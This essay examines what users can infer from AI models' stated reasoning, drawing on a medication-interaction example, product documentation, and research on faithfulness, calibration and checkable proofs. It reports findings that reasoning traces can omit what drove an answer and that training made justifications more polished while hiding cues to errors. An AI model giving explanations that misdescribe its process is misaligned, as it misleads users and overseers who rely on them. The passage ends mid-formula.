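# What users can and cannot know from an AI model's stated reasoning

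## What is an AI's stated reasoning, and what could it tell a user?

Stated reasoning is any text in which an AI model gives reasons for its output. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text by training on very large collections of it, and they now routinely give reasons with their answers. Some of this text comes before the answer, as a long working-out that the user may or may not see, and some comes afterwards, as an explanation in the reply. Researchers first had models write out intermediate steps because the steps improved the answers. Lim, Shin and Hong note in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) that people now also treat the steps as explanations, and use them to judge whether an answer is correct and trustworthy. Steps can improve an answer and still be a poor explanation of it or a poor basis for judging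 it.

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, has a sore back. She asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen, and adds that her sister says it is fine. The chatbot replies that a few days at a low dose is usually acceptable for an otherwise healthy adult. It explains that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, but mainly with longer use. A small panel above the reply, closed until she clicks on it, contains a few sentences about the interaction, the dose and the duration.

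She may want to know four things. The first is whether the answer is right, which depends on pharmacology and the state of her kidneys. The second is what made the model give that answer. It may have been the pharmacology or her remark about her sister, since everything she types can affect the output. The third is whether the answer would change if the details did. For example, the same two drugs are much more dangerous to the kidneys in someone who also takes a diuretic (a "water tablet"), and some lisinopril tablets contain one. She may want to know whether the chatbot would have replied differently if she had mentioned a diuretic. The fourth is whether she can be sure enough of the answer to take the ibuprofen tonight, or only sure enough to ask a pharmacist about it in the morning.

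An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The chatbot could be right about ibuprofen but have reached that answer only because of the sister. It could also have relied on exactly the pharmacology it cites and be wrong because that pharmacology was out of date. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between two questions a rejected loan applicant might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". They write that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble with the distinction. The word "because" makes it harder, since it can introduce an answer to either kind of question. "It is acceptable because the risk comes with long use" is a claim about ibuprofen, but a reader can easily take it for a report of how the chatbot reached its answer.

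### Traces, summaries and later explanations

A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is text in which the model works through the question before it begins the final answer. The answer can therefore depend on the trace as well as the question. But the network also does a great deal of computation for each token that does not appear in the text, and experiments have found traces that omit something that drove the answer.

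A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, typically a few sentences or paragraphs generated by a model. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that a different model writes the summary and that the model that answers never receives it. The summary therefore cannot have contributed to the answer, and at best it accurately describes the trace, which did contribute.

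A post-hoc explanation is one the model writes after giving its answer. The model takes the question and its own answer as input and generates reasons that fit them. These reasons come too late to have caused the answer, but they may still describe the cause correctly. In the ibuprofen reply, the remarks about kidneys come after the answer, so they are a post-hoc explanation, even if the model had made the same points in a trace beforehand.

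If the woman then types "why did you say that?", she gets another post-hoc explanation, and the information available to the model depends on the product. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its programming interface by default gave models older than GPT-5.6 the visible conversation from earlier turns but not their earlier reasoning. Under that default, a model asked to explain itself had to work from the same visible text as the user. GPT-5.6 models receive the earlier reasoning by default where it is available. This gives them better material for an honest account but does not ensure that they use it.

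### What the main products show

At the end of 2026, according to their documentation, the three leading American developers give users and outside developers a summary of the trace but withhold the trace itself.

In the Claude app, a "Thinking" indicator with a timer runs while the model works, and an expandable section then appears above the reply. According to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the section holds a "thought process summary", and reading it can be valuable for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. But the section shows how Claude reached the ibuprofen answer only if the summary accurately reflects the trace and the trace accurately reflects whatever produced the answer, and the user can check neither. The section can also break off, with a notice that the rest is unavailable, when Anthropic's safety systems flag the content as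 potentially harmful.

People who use Claude through another company's product may see less of its reasoning. Anthropic states in its developer guide that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. If a pharmacy chain built a chatbot on one of these models and kept the default setting, it would have no reasoning text to show its customers. Users cannot reliably get around this by asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the reply, because the service may refuse the request.

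OpenAI has much the same policy for its developer interface, whose documentation covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. The company does not expose the raw reasoning tokens and returns a summary only on request. The documentation includes a sample response to a question about the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, describes considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm and then deciding to be brief. The answer is a single plain sentence. For harder questions, a model may generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, so the summary can be far shorter than the trace. Developers can see the number of reasoning tokens but not their content.

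In ChatGPT, users set how much the model thinks with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that a response may begin while ChatGPT continues thinking, with more detail to follow. Even if the reasoning appears in a panel above the finished reply, some of it may have come too late to affect the opening lines.

Google's practice is similar, though its wording is looser. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a developer guide to the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, defines thought summaries as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts, and says that customers pay for the full thoughts although they receive only the summary. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, which covers the same family of models on the company's business platform, says in one place that a panel shows "the full thinking process", but later says that it shows the model's summarized thought process. A customer reading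 this could understandably mistake the summary for the full thoughts.

Some AI companies do make raw traces available. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese company's guide to its V4 models, describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can also see the full text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, calls for returning the raw trace to developers by default, but advises them to show their users a summary. Users may therefore never see the raw trace, even when developers can.

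Older accounts of which developers show their models' reasoning can mislead, because the policies have changed. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in early 2025, it showed users the raw thought process, saying this would make answers easier to understand and check. That June, the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) therefore ranked Anthropic as the most open of the developers it compared. But Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

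The Social Science Research Council also explained why OpenAI had hidden its traces from the start. The company feared that publishing them would create pressure to train "bad thoughts" out of them, making them less useful for monitoring the model, and that traces without this training might contain unsafe material. It also wanted to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. These are serious reasons, but none concerns whether the summary helps its reader.

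### Terms for judging an explanation

Warrant is the support for a belief, or for a decision to rely on an output. It comes in degrees and is different from truth. If the woman takes the ibuprofen because of a lucky guess by the chatbot, her belief that it is safe may be true and still have almost no warrant. If a pharmacist checks her records and tells her the same thing, she has strong warrant, even if the records happen to contain a mistake.

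An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what caused the model's output. If the sister's remark changed the answer and the explanation mentions only kidneys, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the pharmacology is correct. An explanation can be unfaithful even when every sentence in it is true. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells an applicant which income, job tenure and loan size would have won approval, but deliberately leaves out that being a man would also have won it.

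Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The remarks about kidneys are plausible because they sound like what a pharmacist would say. Tone also adds to plausibility. A sample summary from Google Cloud, for a school-level quadratic equation, includes the line "My gut tells me to try factoring". This can't be literally true of a model, but it makes the passage read like a competent person's recollection, and a reader may well trust it as they would trust that person.

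Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the claims that a well-calibrated source holds at 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If the chatbot answers questions about 100 pairs of medicines, gets 80 right, and marks every answer "80% sure", it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The woman learns how often it errs, but not whether its answer about ibuprofen with lisinopril is one of the errors. If it instead marks each of the 80 right answers "95% sure" and each of the 20 wrong ones "90% sure", its discrimination is perfect, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But its calibration is poor, and a user who sees only a single answer marked "90% sure" will be badly misled, because every answer with that mark is wrong.

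Overreliance is acting on a model's output when it is wrong or poorly supported. The woman overrelies if she takes ibuprofen for three weeks because of an answer about taking it for a few days. She also overrelies if she follows the answer when her tablets contain a diuretic that the chatbot never asked about, even if her kidneys come to no harm. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing but badly chosen explanation can cause overreliance. In their example, a doctor follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation does not conflict with what the doctor already believes.

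The woman needs to know how far she can rely on the answer on her screen. A convenient name for this goal is epistemic clarity. An explanation should leave its reader knowing what the output supports, how strongly, and what it leaves unsettled. The phrase is not an established technical term, and researchers pursue all or much of this goal under other names. Lim and colleagues study "trust calibration" alongside the ability to find errors, others write of appropriate reliance, and Martens and colleagues call for explanations that are "clear, truthful and actionable". If the reply to her ibuprofen question had epistemic clarity, she would learn that it covers a few days' use by an adult with healthy kidneys, and how good the evidence for that is. She would also learn that the answer depends on whether her blood pressure tablets contain a diuretic, which she can check on the box.

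## Why should explanations aim at justified belief rather than trust or understanding?

Epistemic clarity is one of several things an explanation might be for. A company may want its explanations to make customers trust a product, a teacher may want pupils to understand the subject, and a rejected loan applicant may want grounds for an appeal. The case for putting justified belief first has three premises:

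1. People act on a model's outputs without being able to inspect how the model produced them.
2. An explanation is a means to an end, so its quality depends on how well it serves that end.
3. For someone deciding whether to act on an output, the end is a belief that fits the evidence, with as much confidence as the evidence supports.

If all three are true, an explanation fails when it makes a reader more confident without making her belief fit the evidence better, even if she finds the explanation satisfying.

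Few people dispute that users cannot inspect the process. The woman who asked about ibuprofen sees at most a summary of the chatbot's reasoning, and access to the whole network would not help her. Páez (2019) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that someone could examine a neural network's training data, structure and all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and still not understand a particular decision.

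### Explanation as a means to an end

The second premise comes from Buchholz (2022), who applies means-end epistemology in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. This approach treats norms of belief as practical advice. Given an aim that concerns belief or knowledge, a person ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that aim. In Buchholz's example, Anne wants to hold only true beliefs. She thinks the bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, but in fact the salary on her application had transposed digits. Given her aim, she ought to adopt whatever means would replace the false belief with the true one.

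On this account, choosing an explanation requires knowing what it is about, who will receive it and what further goal it should serve. Suppose a loan applicant with no training in machine learning asks why the bank's system turned her down. She is asking about the decision, so a detailed description of the system's internal processes would be the wrong explanation, even if it were accurate. A general statement of why her details led to a refusal would suit her better. If she were also interested in machine learning, she might ask how the system works inside, and would then need a second explanation.

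The further goal can rule out an otherwise suitable explanation. Suppose the bank tells her that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. Buchholz concludes from the literature that such a statement can help her contest the decision but is a poor guide to getting a loan later, because it ignores how the facts about her affect one another. For example, if she changes jobs to earn £45,000, the bank may refuse her again because she has been in the new job for only a month.

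Buchholz's account leaves the choice of end open, so a soothing explanation would count as good if the goal were to soothe. The third premise therefore needs its own defence, and Anne's case provides one. If the bank had sent her a well-written letter about income thresholds, she would probably have found it satisfying because it agreed with what she already thought, and she might have spent a year trying to earn more. A one-line note about the digits would have led her to phone the bank immediately. Her next step depends on what she believes, so she needs an accurate belief whatever else she wants from the bank.

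The premise is about fitting the evidence rather than truth for two reasons. First, Anne could achieve her aim of holding only true beliefs by believing nothing, so a sensible standard must also count needless doubt as a fault. Second, the woman with the sore back has to judge the chatbot's answer by the evidence she has, because she cannot compare it with the truth about her kidneys.

Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence that a few days of ibuprofen would be safe for her, and she is 70% sure. She then reads the paragraph about kidneys and becomes 90% sure. If the chatbot would have produced an equally good paragraph for a wrong answer, the paragraph was no evidence, and her belief now fits the evidence worse than before. A warning that some lisinopril tablets contain a diuretic would have been the better explanation, even though it might have lowered her confidence to 50% until she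 looked at the box.

The argument applies only to people deciding whether to rely on an output. A student reading the same output to learn pharmacology has a different purpose and may reasonably judge it by a different standard.

### The case for trust, appeal and understanding

The best argument for aiming at trust is that people can lose a great deal by distrusting a good system. Bishop and Trout's *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* describes a very wide range of prediction problems on which simple statistical rules are as reliable as human experts, and typically more so. Someone who overrules such a rule on a hunch will usually do worse. Fostering trust is the stated goal of some of the best-known methods for explaining AI systems, and it is a reasonable goal when the system is reliable.

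If the goal is trust, a charming explanation of a bad system achieves it just as well as an explanation of a good one. Páez adds that even a clear explanation of an accurate system may not produce trust. Trust involves a decision to accept an output and act on it, which depends on a person's goals, resources and attitude to risk. Two people could read the same reply about ibuprofen, agree on how likely it is to be right, and still reasonably act differently because one of them can easily ask a pharmacist. An explanation can help both of them judge the evidence, but each still has to decide whether to take the tablet.

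Helping people contest decisions is a stronger candidate for the aim of explanations, because it protects them from institutions with power over them. An applicant can challenge a bank's stated reason without knowing how accurate its system generally is, but she needs an accurate belief about what drove the decision in her case. The lender in Martens and colleagues' example withheld the fact she would need for a complaint, which was that being a man was an advantage. She also needs someone with a duty to reconsider the decision, which no explanation can supply. Anne could know all about the transposed digits and still get nowhere if the bank heard no appeals. Buchholz observed in 2022 that the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act, then a draft, required transparency without specifying what the recipient should come to know or understand.

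Understanding is the strongest alternative to justified belief, because someone who understands a subject sees how its facts connect and can work out new cases. If the woman understands that ibuprofen and diuretics can each affect the kidneys, she has a reason to worry about the combination even if the chatbot never mentions it. Being told only that the answer is 95% likely to be right would not help her once her tablets changed.

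Páez argues that research on explainable AI should aim for understanding. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, and Páez thinks that explanations of many machine learning models cannot meet this requirement. Understanding, in Páez's view, does not require strict truth. For example, physicists understand a good deal about gases from a model in which molecules have no size. Páez calls such useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Similarly, a well-known method called LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that behaves much the same for cases close to the one being explained. The simple model is false as a description of the whole system, but a loan officer may learn a lot from it about applicants similar to the current one. Páez also wants explanations to suit their audience. Many researchers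 build explanations that suit only themselves, but a doctor or parole officer who uses an AI system is not going to become a computer scientist.

A simplification is only safe for a reader who knows where it stops being accurate. "Ibuprofen strains the kidneys mainly with longer use" is helpful to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone who takes a diuretic, and neither can tell from the sentence whether it applies to them. To use it safely, a reader also has to know which people and doses the evidence covers. So even an explanation meant to produce understanding has to convey what the evidence supports.

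### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In mathematics, people can be justified in believing a theorem with almost no understanding of why it is true. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a proof passes, and the formal statement means what people take it to mean, they can be very confident that the theorem is true. This would hold even if an AI system generated a proof so long and strange that no mathematician could yet describe the idea behind it. If belief required understanding, mathematicians would have to suspend judgement on a result whose every step a machine had verified, and a clear lecture could still persuade them to accept a proof with a hidden gap.

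Theoretical computer scientists already face a version of this problem. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that AI tools increasingly produce work comparable to papers at major conferences, with almost no human contribution. The programme committee of STOC, a leading annual conference in the field, has responded with new rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it significantly easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors having to understand the problem or why it is studied.

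Each submission must now include a video in which at least one author explains the paper. Authors may submit at most five papers, must put their names on them and must agree to have them posted publicly. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose how they used it. The changes are partly a response to the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing.

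The committee wants the video because a conference is also a place to meet, and a talk is of little help to the audience if the speaker cannot answer basic questions about the result or say what to try next. Reviewers will still mainly evaluate the paper, and the video checks that the authors understand the result and can present it. The committee does not argue that a theorem is less likely to be true because its authors do not understand it. The rules, which the committee calls experiments, therefore treat understanding as valuable for teaching, for conversation and for finding the next problem. These are good reasons to want understanding, but a person can be justified in believing the theorem without it.

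Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, disagrees, holding that a belief is knowledge only if someone can give the grounds for it. On this view, language models reliably pass on information but cannot supply reflective justification. If people come to accept reliable answers in place of grounds, society will understand less and be worse at checking what it believes. That danger is a good reason for schools and professions to keep teaching people how to give grounds. But Hila also assumes that models only transmit information whose grounds people have already established, and the papers that worry STOC show that this is no longer true. Their results are new. The proofs contain the grounds for anyone willing to study them, and people can believe such a theorem before they come to understand it.

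### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor guide

Understanding appeals partly because it seems easy to recognise. The woman cannot directly observe whether her belief fits the evidence, but she notices when an explanation makes sense to her. Trout (2002) argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although scientists and laypeople use it as a sign of one. Trout traces the feeling partly to overconfidence, which leads people to overrate their grasp of a subject, and to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem obvious once they know it. Hindsight bias probably helps a post-hoc explanation make sense to its reader, who already knows the answer when reading the reasons. Trout's *Start Making Sense*, a short piece for general readers, uses the example of the medieval theory that foul air causes disease, which once gave people the same sense of understanding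 that the theory of microbes gives them now.

People keep relying on the feeling of clarity because, as Nguyen (2021) notes in *The Seductions of Clarity*, nobody has time to get to the bottom of every question. They need a rough signal that they have thought enough about one matter and can move on to the next, so they keep thinking while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get them to stop before they find the flaws.

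Ease of reading is one part of the signal. Nguyen cites studies in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or set in a more legible font. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that this habit works well where true statements outnumber false ones, and works better as the proportion of true statements rises. So if a chatbot is usually right, a user who believes its fluent prose will usually be right too, and will have little reason to change the habit. But if the chatbot's wrong answers are just as fluent as its right ones, fluency cannot help her find the wrong ones.

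A more elaborate imitation reproduces the whole experience of understanding: scattered facts fall into place and new explanations come easily. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which can explain any event in seconds, and the simple numerical scores that bureaucracies use. People who design such systems to manipulate others have an advantage over honest inquirers because they can put all their effort into appeal, without having to get anything right. But an environment can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. Nguyen compares this to an excellent pastry shop, which is a bad place for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm.

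Language models may create such an environment. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Models learn to produce text that people find compelling, and Chacón Sartori argues that this favours lovely explanations.

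Chacón Sartori tested how closely good explanations and good results go together by having models work on two technical tasks and explain their choices. One task was tuning a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code, and the other was choosing the settings for training a machine learning system. On the task where measurements revealed little about the underlying causes, the models often acted successfully but gave the wrong reasons, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. On the task where measurements revealed more, the rate of correct explanation was 30 points higher than the success rate. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell the cases apart. However, two tasks give only limited support for a general claim, and the combined difference of 61 points has a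 wide margin of error, from 33 to 91.

Trout advises scientists to largely ignore the feeling and judge explanations by prediction and testing. Nguyen objects that this suits a community of researchers working over generations, but not a person with limited time who must decide tonight. Trout is right about science, and Nguyen is right about people like the woman, who won't run a trial and will stop reading when the matter feels settled. A well-designed explanation can at least avoid giving her that feeling too early. If the reply ends by asking whether her tablets contain a diuretic, she will be slightly dissatisfied, which is appropriate until she has checked.

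An older proposal, Besold and Uckelman's *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), comes close to making satisfaction the goal. They write that a person who asks for an explanation has an "epistemic longing" to satisfy. Telling a rejected applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" gives a reason, but it explains as little as telling a child who wants more sweets "because I said so".

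Their conditions are stricter than the phrase suggests. A reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. These conditions rule out the letter about income thresholds, which would have given Anne false information. But they do not require the explanation to convey how strongly the reason supports the conclusion. The remark about kidneys meets all three conditions, and it could satisfy the woman's longing while leaving her far too sure. Sometimes an honest explanation cannot satisfy the longing, because nobody knows the answer.

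### Can a model give testimony?

People also form justified beliefs by taking someone's word, without an explanation. If the pharmacist tells the woman that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine, she can be justified in believing it without understanding the pharmacology. Philosophers call this testimony. If a chatbot could give testimony, she might be justified in believing its answer even if its stated reasons were bad.

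A hearer normally assumes that a speaker is likely to be right about the subject (competence) and is saying what he believes (sincerity). She also counts on being able to question him and hold him responsible if he misleads her (answerability).

Researchers can measure a model's competence by scoring its answers. Its sincerity is more doubtful, because philosophers disagree about whether a model has beliefs to express. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that only something able to be a cooperative speaker can make an assertion, and that language models lack this ability, though they may still transmit knowledge in some other way.

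Answerability is the most practical of the three. According to an online forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, answerability helps the public because speakers stake some reputation on what they assert, so others can track how reliable they are and ask them follow-up questions. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, but Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that this is not enough. They hold that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model with further training for correctness may meet the first requirement, but it fails the second, because nobody can do anything to it comparable to taking away a pharmacist's licence for bad advice.

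They also discuss cases in which a person uses an AI system to make an assertion by proxy. If a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and stands behind the answers, the chain could be the speaker, and a customer would have someone to hold responsible. Similarly, one of the STOC committee's reasons for naming authors on papers is that they "should be willing to stand behind their work", whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

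*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes the opposing view that people already treat a model's factual answers as testimony. They check answers where they can, adjust their trust to the subject, look for corroboration, and don't dismiss an answer just because a machine produced it. This fairly describes how many people behave, but they also check one bathroom scale against another, so the behaviour does not show that they are relying on a speaker's word.

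Stated reasoning often contains claims about the model as well as the world. "I considered the dose" describes how the model reached its answer, and a record of correct answers about medicines does not show that this description is accurate. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a model's self-report as evidence. The report must refer to the state it seems to be about, and that state must have helped cause the report. Šekrst examined models' reports about their own minds and found that those of trained models varied with the wording of the question and showed no dependence on an internal state. The same conditions make sense for "I considered the dose", which is evidence about the process only if something in the process led the model to write it.

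One could object that a source need not be a speaker to be believed, since people rightly believe thermometers, which are neither sincere nor answerable. The same is true of the statistical rules that Bishop and Trout describe, which often predict better than experts. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) offers a way to fit this objection with the fact that chatbots converse. It treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects chatbots with the study of scientific instruments. On this account, the woman could play along with "I considered the dose" while treating the answer as she would a reading on a dial.

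She would still need grounds for believing the dial. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reviews what grounds philosophers have required. Keith Lehrer requires a person to have a trustworthy basis for accepting what an instrument shows and to be able to answer objections to it. Ernest Sosa lets the basis come from experience, so the support for believing an instrument grows each time it proves right. Freiman objects that such theories were made for gauges and indicator lights and barely address the content of sentences. He proposes a separate category of "technology-based beliefs" for what people learn from machines that talk.

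The range of questions a chatbot answers matters more to the woman than the name of the category. A driver who has used a fuel gauge for a month knows how far to trust it, because it measures only one thing. A chatbot answers questions about anything, so the good advice it gave her about her boiler is weak evidence that its advice about her kidneys is good. *On Trusting Chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. The woman doesn't need a sincere and answerable speaker if she has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable on questions like hers, but a few fluent sentences about her kidneys don't give her that evidence.

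## When is a stated reason evidence that the answer is right?

A stated reason can support an answer as an argument, as a report or as a sign of competence. It works as an argument if the reader can check that the premises are true and that the answer follows from them. It works as a report if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer and that process is reliable. It works as a sign of competence if models that give reasons like it tend to be right, even if the reader can't check the reasoning or the process.

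Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the sore back, "I looked up your tablets and they contain a diuretic, so ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen." She can check the argument's main premise by reading the ingredients on the box. The chatbot's report that it looked the tablets up supports the advice only if it really did so, and in a good source. Mentioning the diuretic is also a sign of competence, because a careful pharmacist would bring it up. One sentence can give all three kinds of evidence, and a reader who finds it persuasive may not know which kind persuaded her.

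### A good argument with the wrong history

A stated reason can show that an answer is right even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. Suppose a chatbot says that eight people owe £12 each on a bill of £96, "because 8 × 12 = 96". The network may have reached £12 by some shortcut that didn't involve this multiplication. The diners can still check the answer by multiplying 8 by 12 themselves, because whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on what caused it to be written.

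Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, conclude that when a person faces a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps them check the answer. They point out that people often solve a problem by quick intuition and justify the answer slowly afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they found the answer, but it may still let someone else confirm that the answer is right. A list of a large model's weights would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help with the decision.

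A stated reason can reveal a bad method. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and its explanation highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, although it may still be correct. That inference depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system actually reached the diagnosis, and the evidence on faithfulness is mixed.

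How an argument was produced matters more when its premises do not guarantee its conclusion. No further fact about the bill could change the product of 8 × 12 from 96, but one more fact could reverse the case for taking ibuprofen, which consists of selected considerations. If the sister's remark tilted the chatbot towards "yes", the chatbot may have generated only the reasons in favour. The woman could look up every sentence, find them all true, and still be misled by what the chatbot left out.

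### How much a convincing explanation should change a belief

When the reader cannot check the argument, she can still ask how often explanations like this one come with right answers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, and that a convincing rationale accompanies 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that there is a check that 95% of right answers pass and only 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the numbers come out like this:

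| What the reader observes | Right answers (of 800) | Wrong answers (of 200) | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing rationale | 760 | 170 | 760 / 930 = 82% |
| A passed check | 760 | 20 | 760 / 780 = 97% |

The convincing rationale raises the user's confidence that the answer is right from 80% to only about 82%, while the check raises it to about 97%. Both accompany right answers equally often, so the difference arises entirely because the check accompanies wrong answers less often.

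The general rule is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. To update them, multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is right divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if right) / P(evidence if wrong)

How strongly an explanation supports an answer depends on how much likelier the explanation is when the answer is right than when it is wrong. That ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1, for the rationale, which raises the odds that the answer is right to about 4.5 to 1. The check has a ratio of 95/10, or 9.5, which raises the odds to 38 to 1. An explanation can be detailed, expert in tone and correct in most of its sentences, and still have a ratio close to 1.

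She can learn more from a poor explanation than from a good one. In the same example, 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones come without a convincing rationale, so an answer with an unconvincing rationale has only a 57% chance of being right. That should lower her confidence a lot, whereas a convincing rationale should raise it very little.

The 95% and 85% are invented, but an experiment gives an idea of the real ratios. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the explanations, but most couldn't have solved the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

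| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Post-hoc explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the acceptance rates and measure how strongly convincing a reader like this indicates that the answer is right. If she is 80% confident in the answer beforehand and a full trace convinces her, her confidence should rise to about 85%. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgments, so the differences between the kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance, but none of the ratios is close to 9.5.

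Better models do not necessarily write more informative explanations. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's justifications help a rater tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, and they lost points mainly on wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues also followed one small model, Tulu, through its training. They looked at its wrong answers to school-level maths problems that had fooled raters who saw no justification. When raters saw the justification, they caught 72% of these errors at an early stage of training, but only 60% after a further stage in which the model learned from preferences between pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the justifications became more polished and lost cues that had revealed errors. The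 raters in these comparisons were language models, so the figures for people may differ. If the pattern holds, a better model's answers are more likely to be right to begin with, but its explanations are less useful for judging whether a particular answer is right.

Judging a model's competence by its explanation also assumes that success and correct explanation go together. Chacón Sartori studied two technical tasks and found both success without a correct explanation and correct explanation without success.

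### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

The 10% in the example needs a basis. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a check is evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. They borrow the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

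In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's need for a projector, and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, this check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, but the organiser knows how weak it is and can check more requirements. She has to choose them herself, because the model could show her only the 19 that hold. An ordinary explanation has this weakness, since the model chooses what goes into it.

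Some checks are much stronger for the same effort. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) by hand takes a long time. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues also use, checks a claimed product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product fails at least half the time, so it passes five tests, with a new random column each time, at most once in 32.

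Zhang and colleagues allow for people making mistakes when they check. If mistakes make a correct product seem to fail in 2% of tests, it will pass all five tests only about 90% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. The paper's results are theorems and simulations between models, with no human participants, so how reliably tired people carry out such checks has yet to be measured.

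### Why some subjects are easier to check

A striking recent example of a checkable answer is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, different inputs close to that point give different outputs. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the whole map.

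In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this is false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found the counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With the variables renamed, the map sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

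- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
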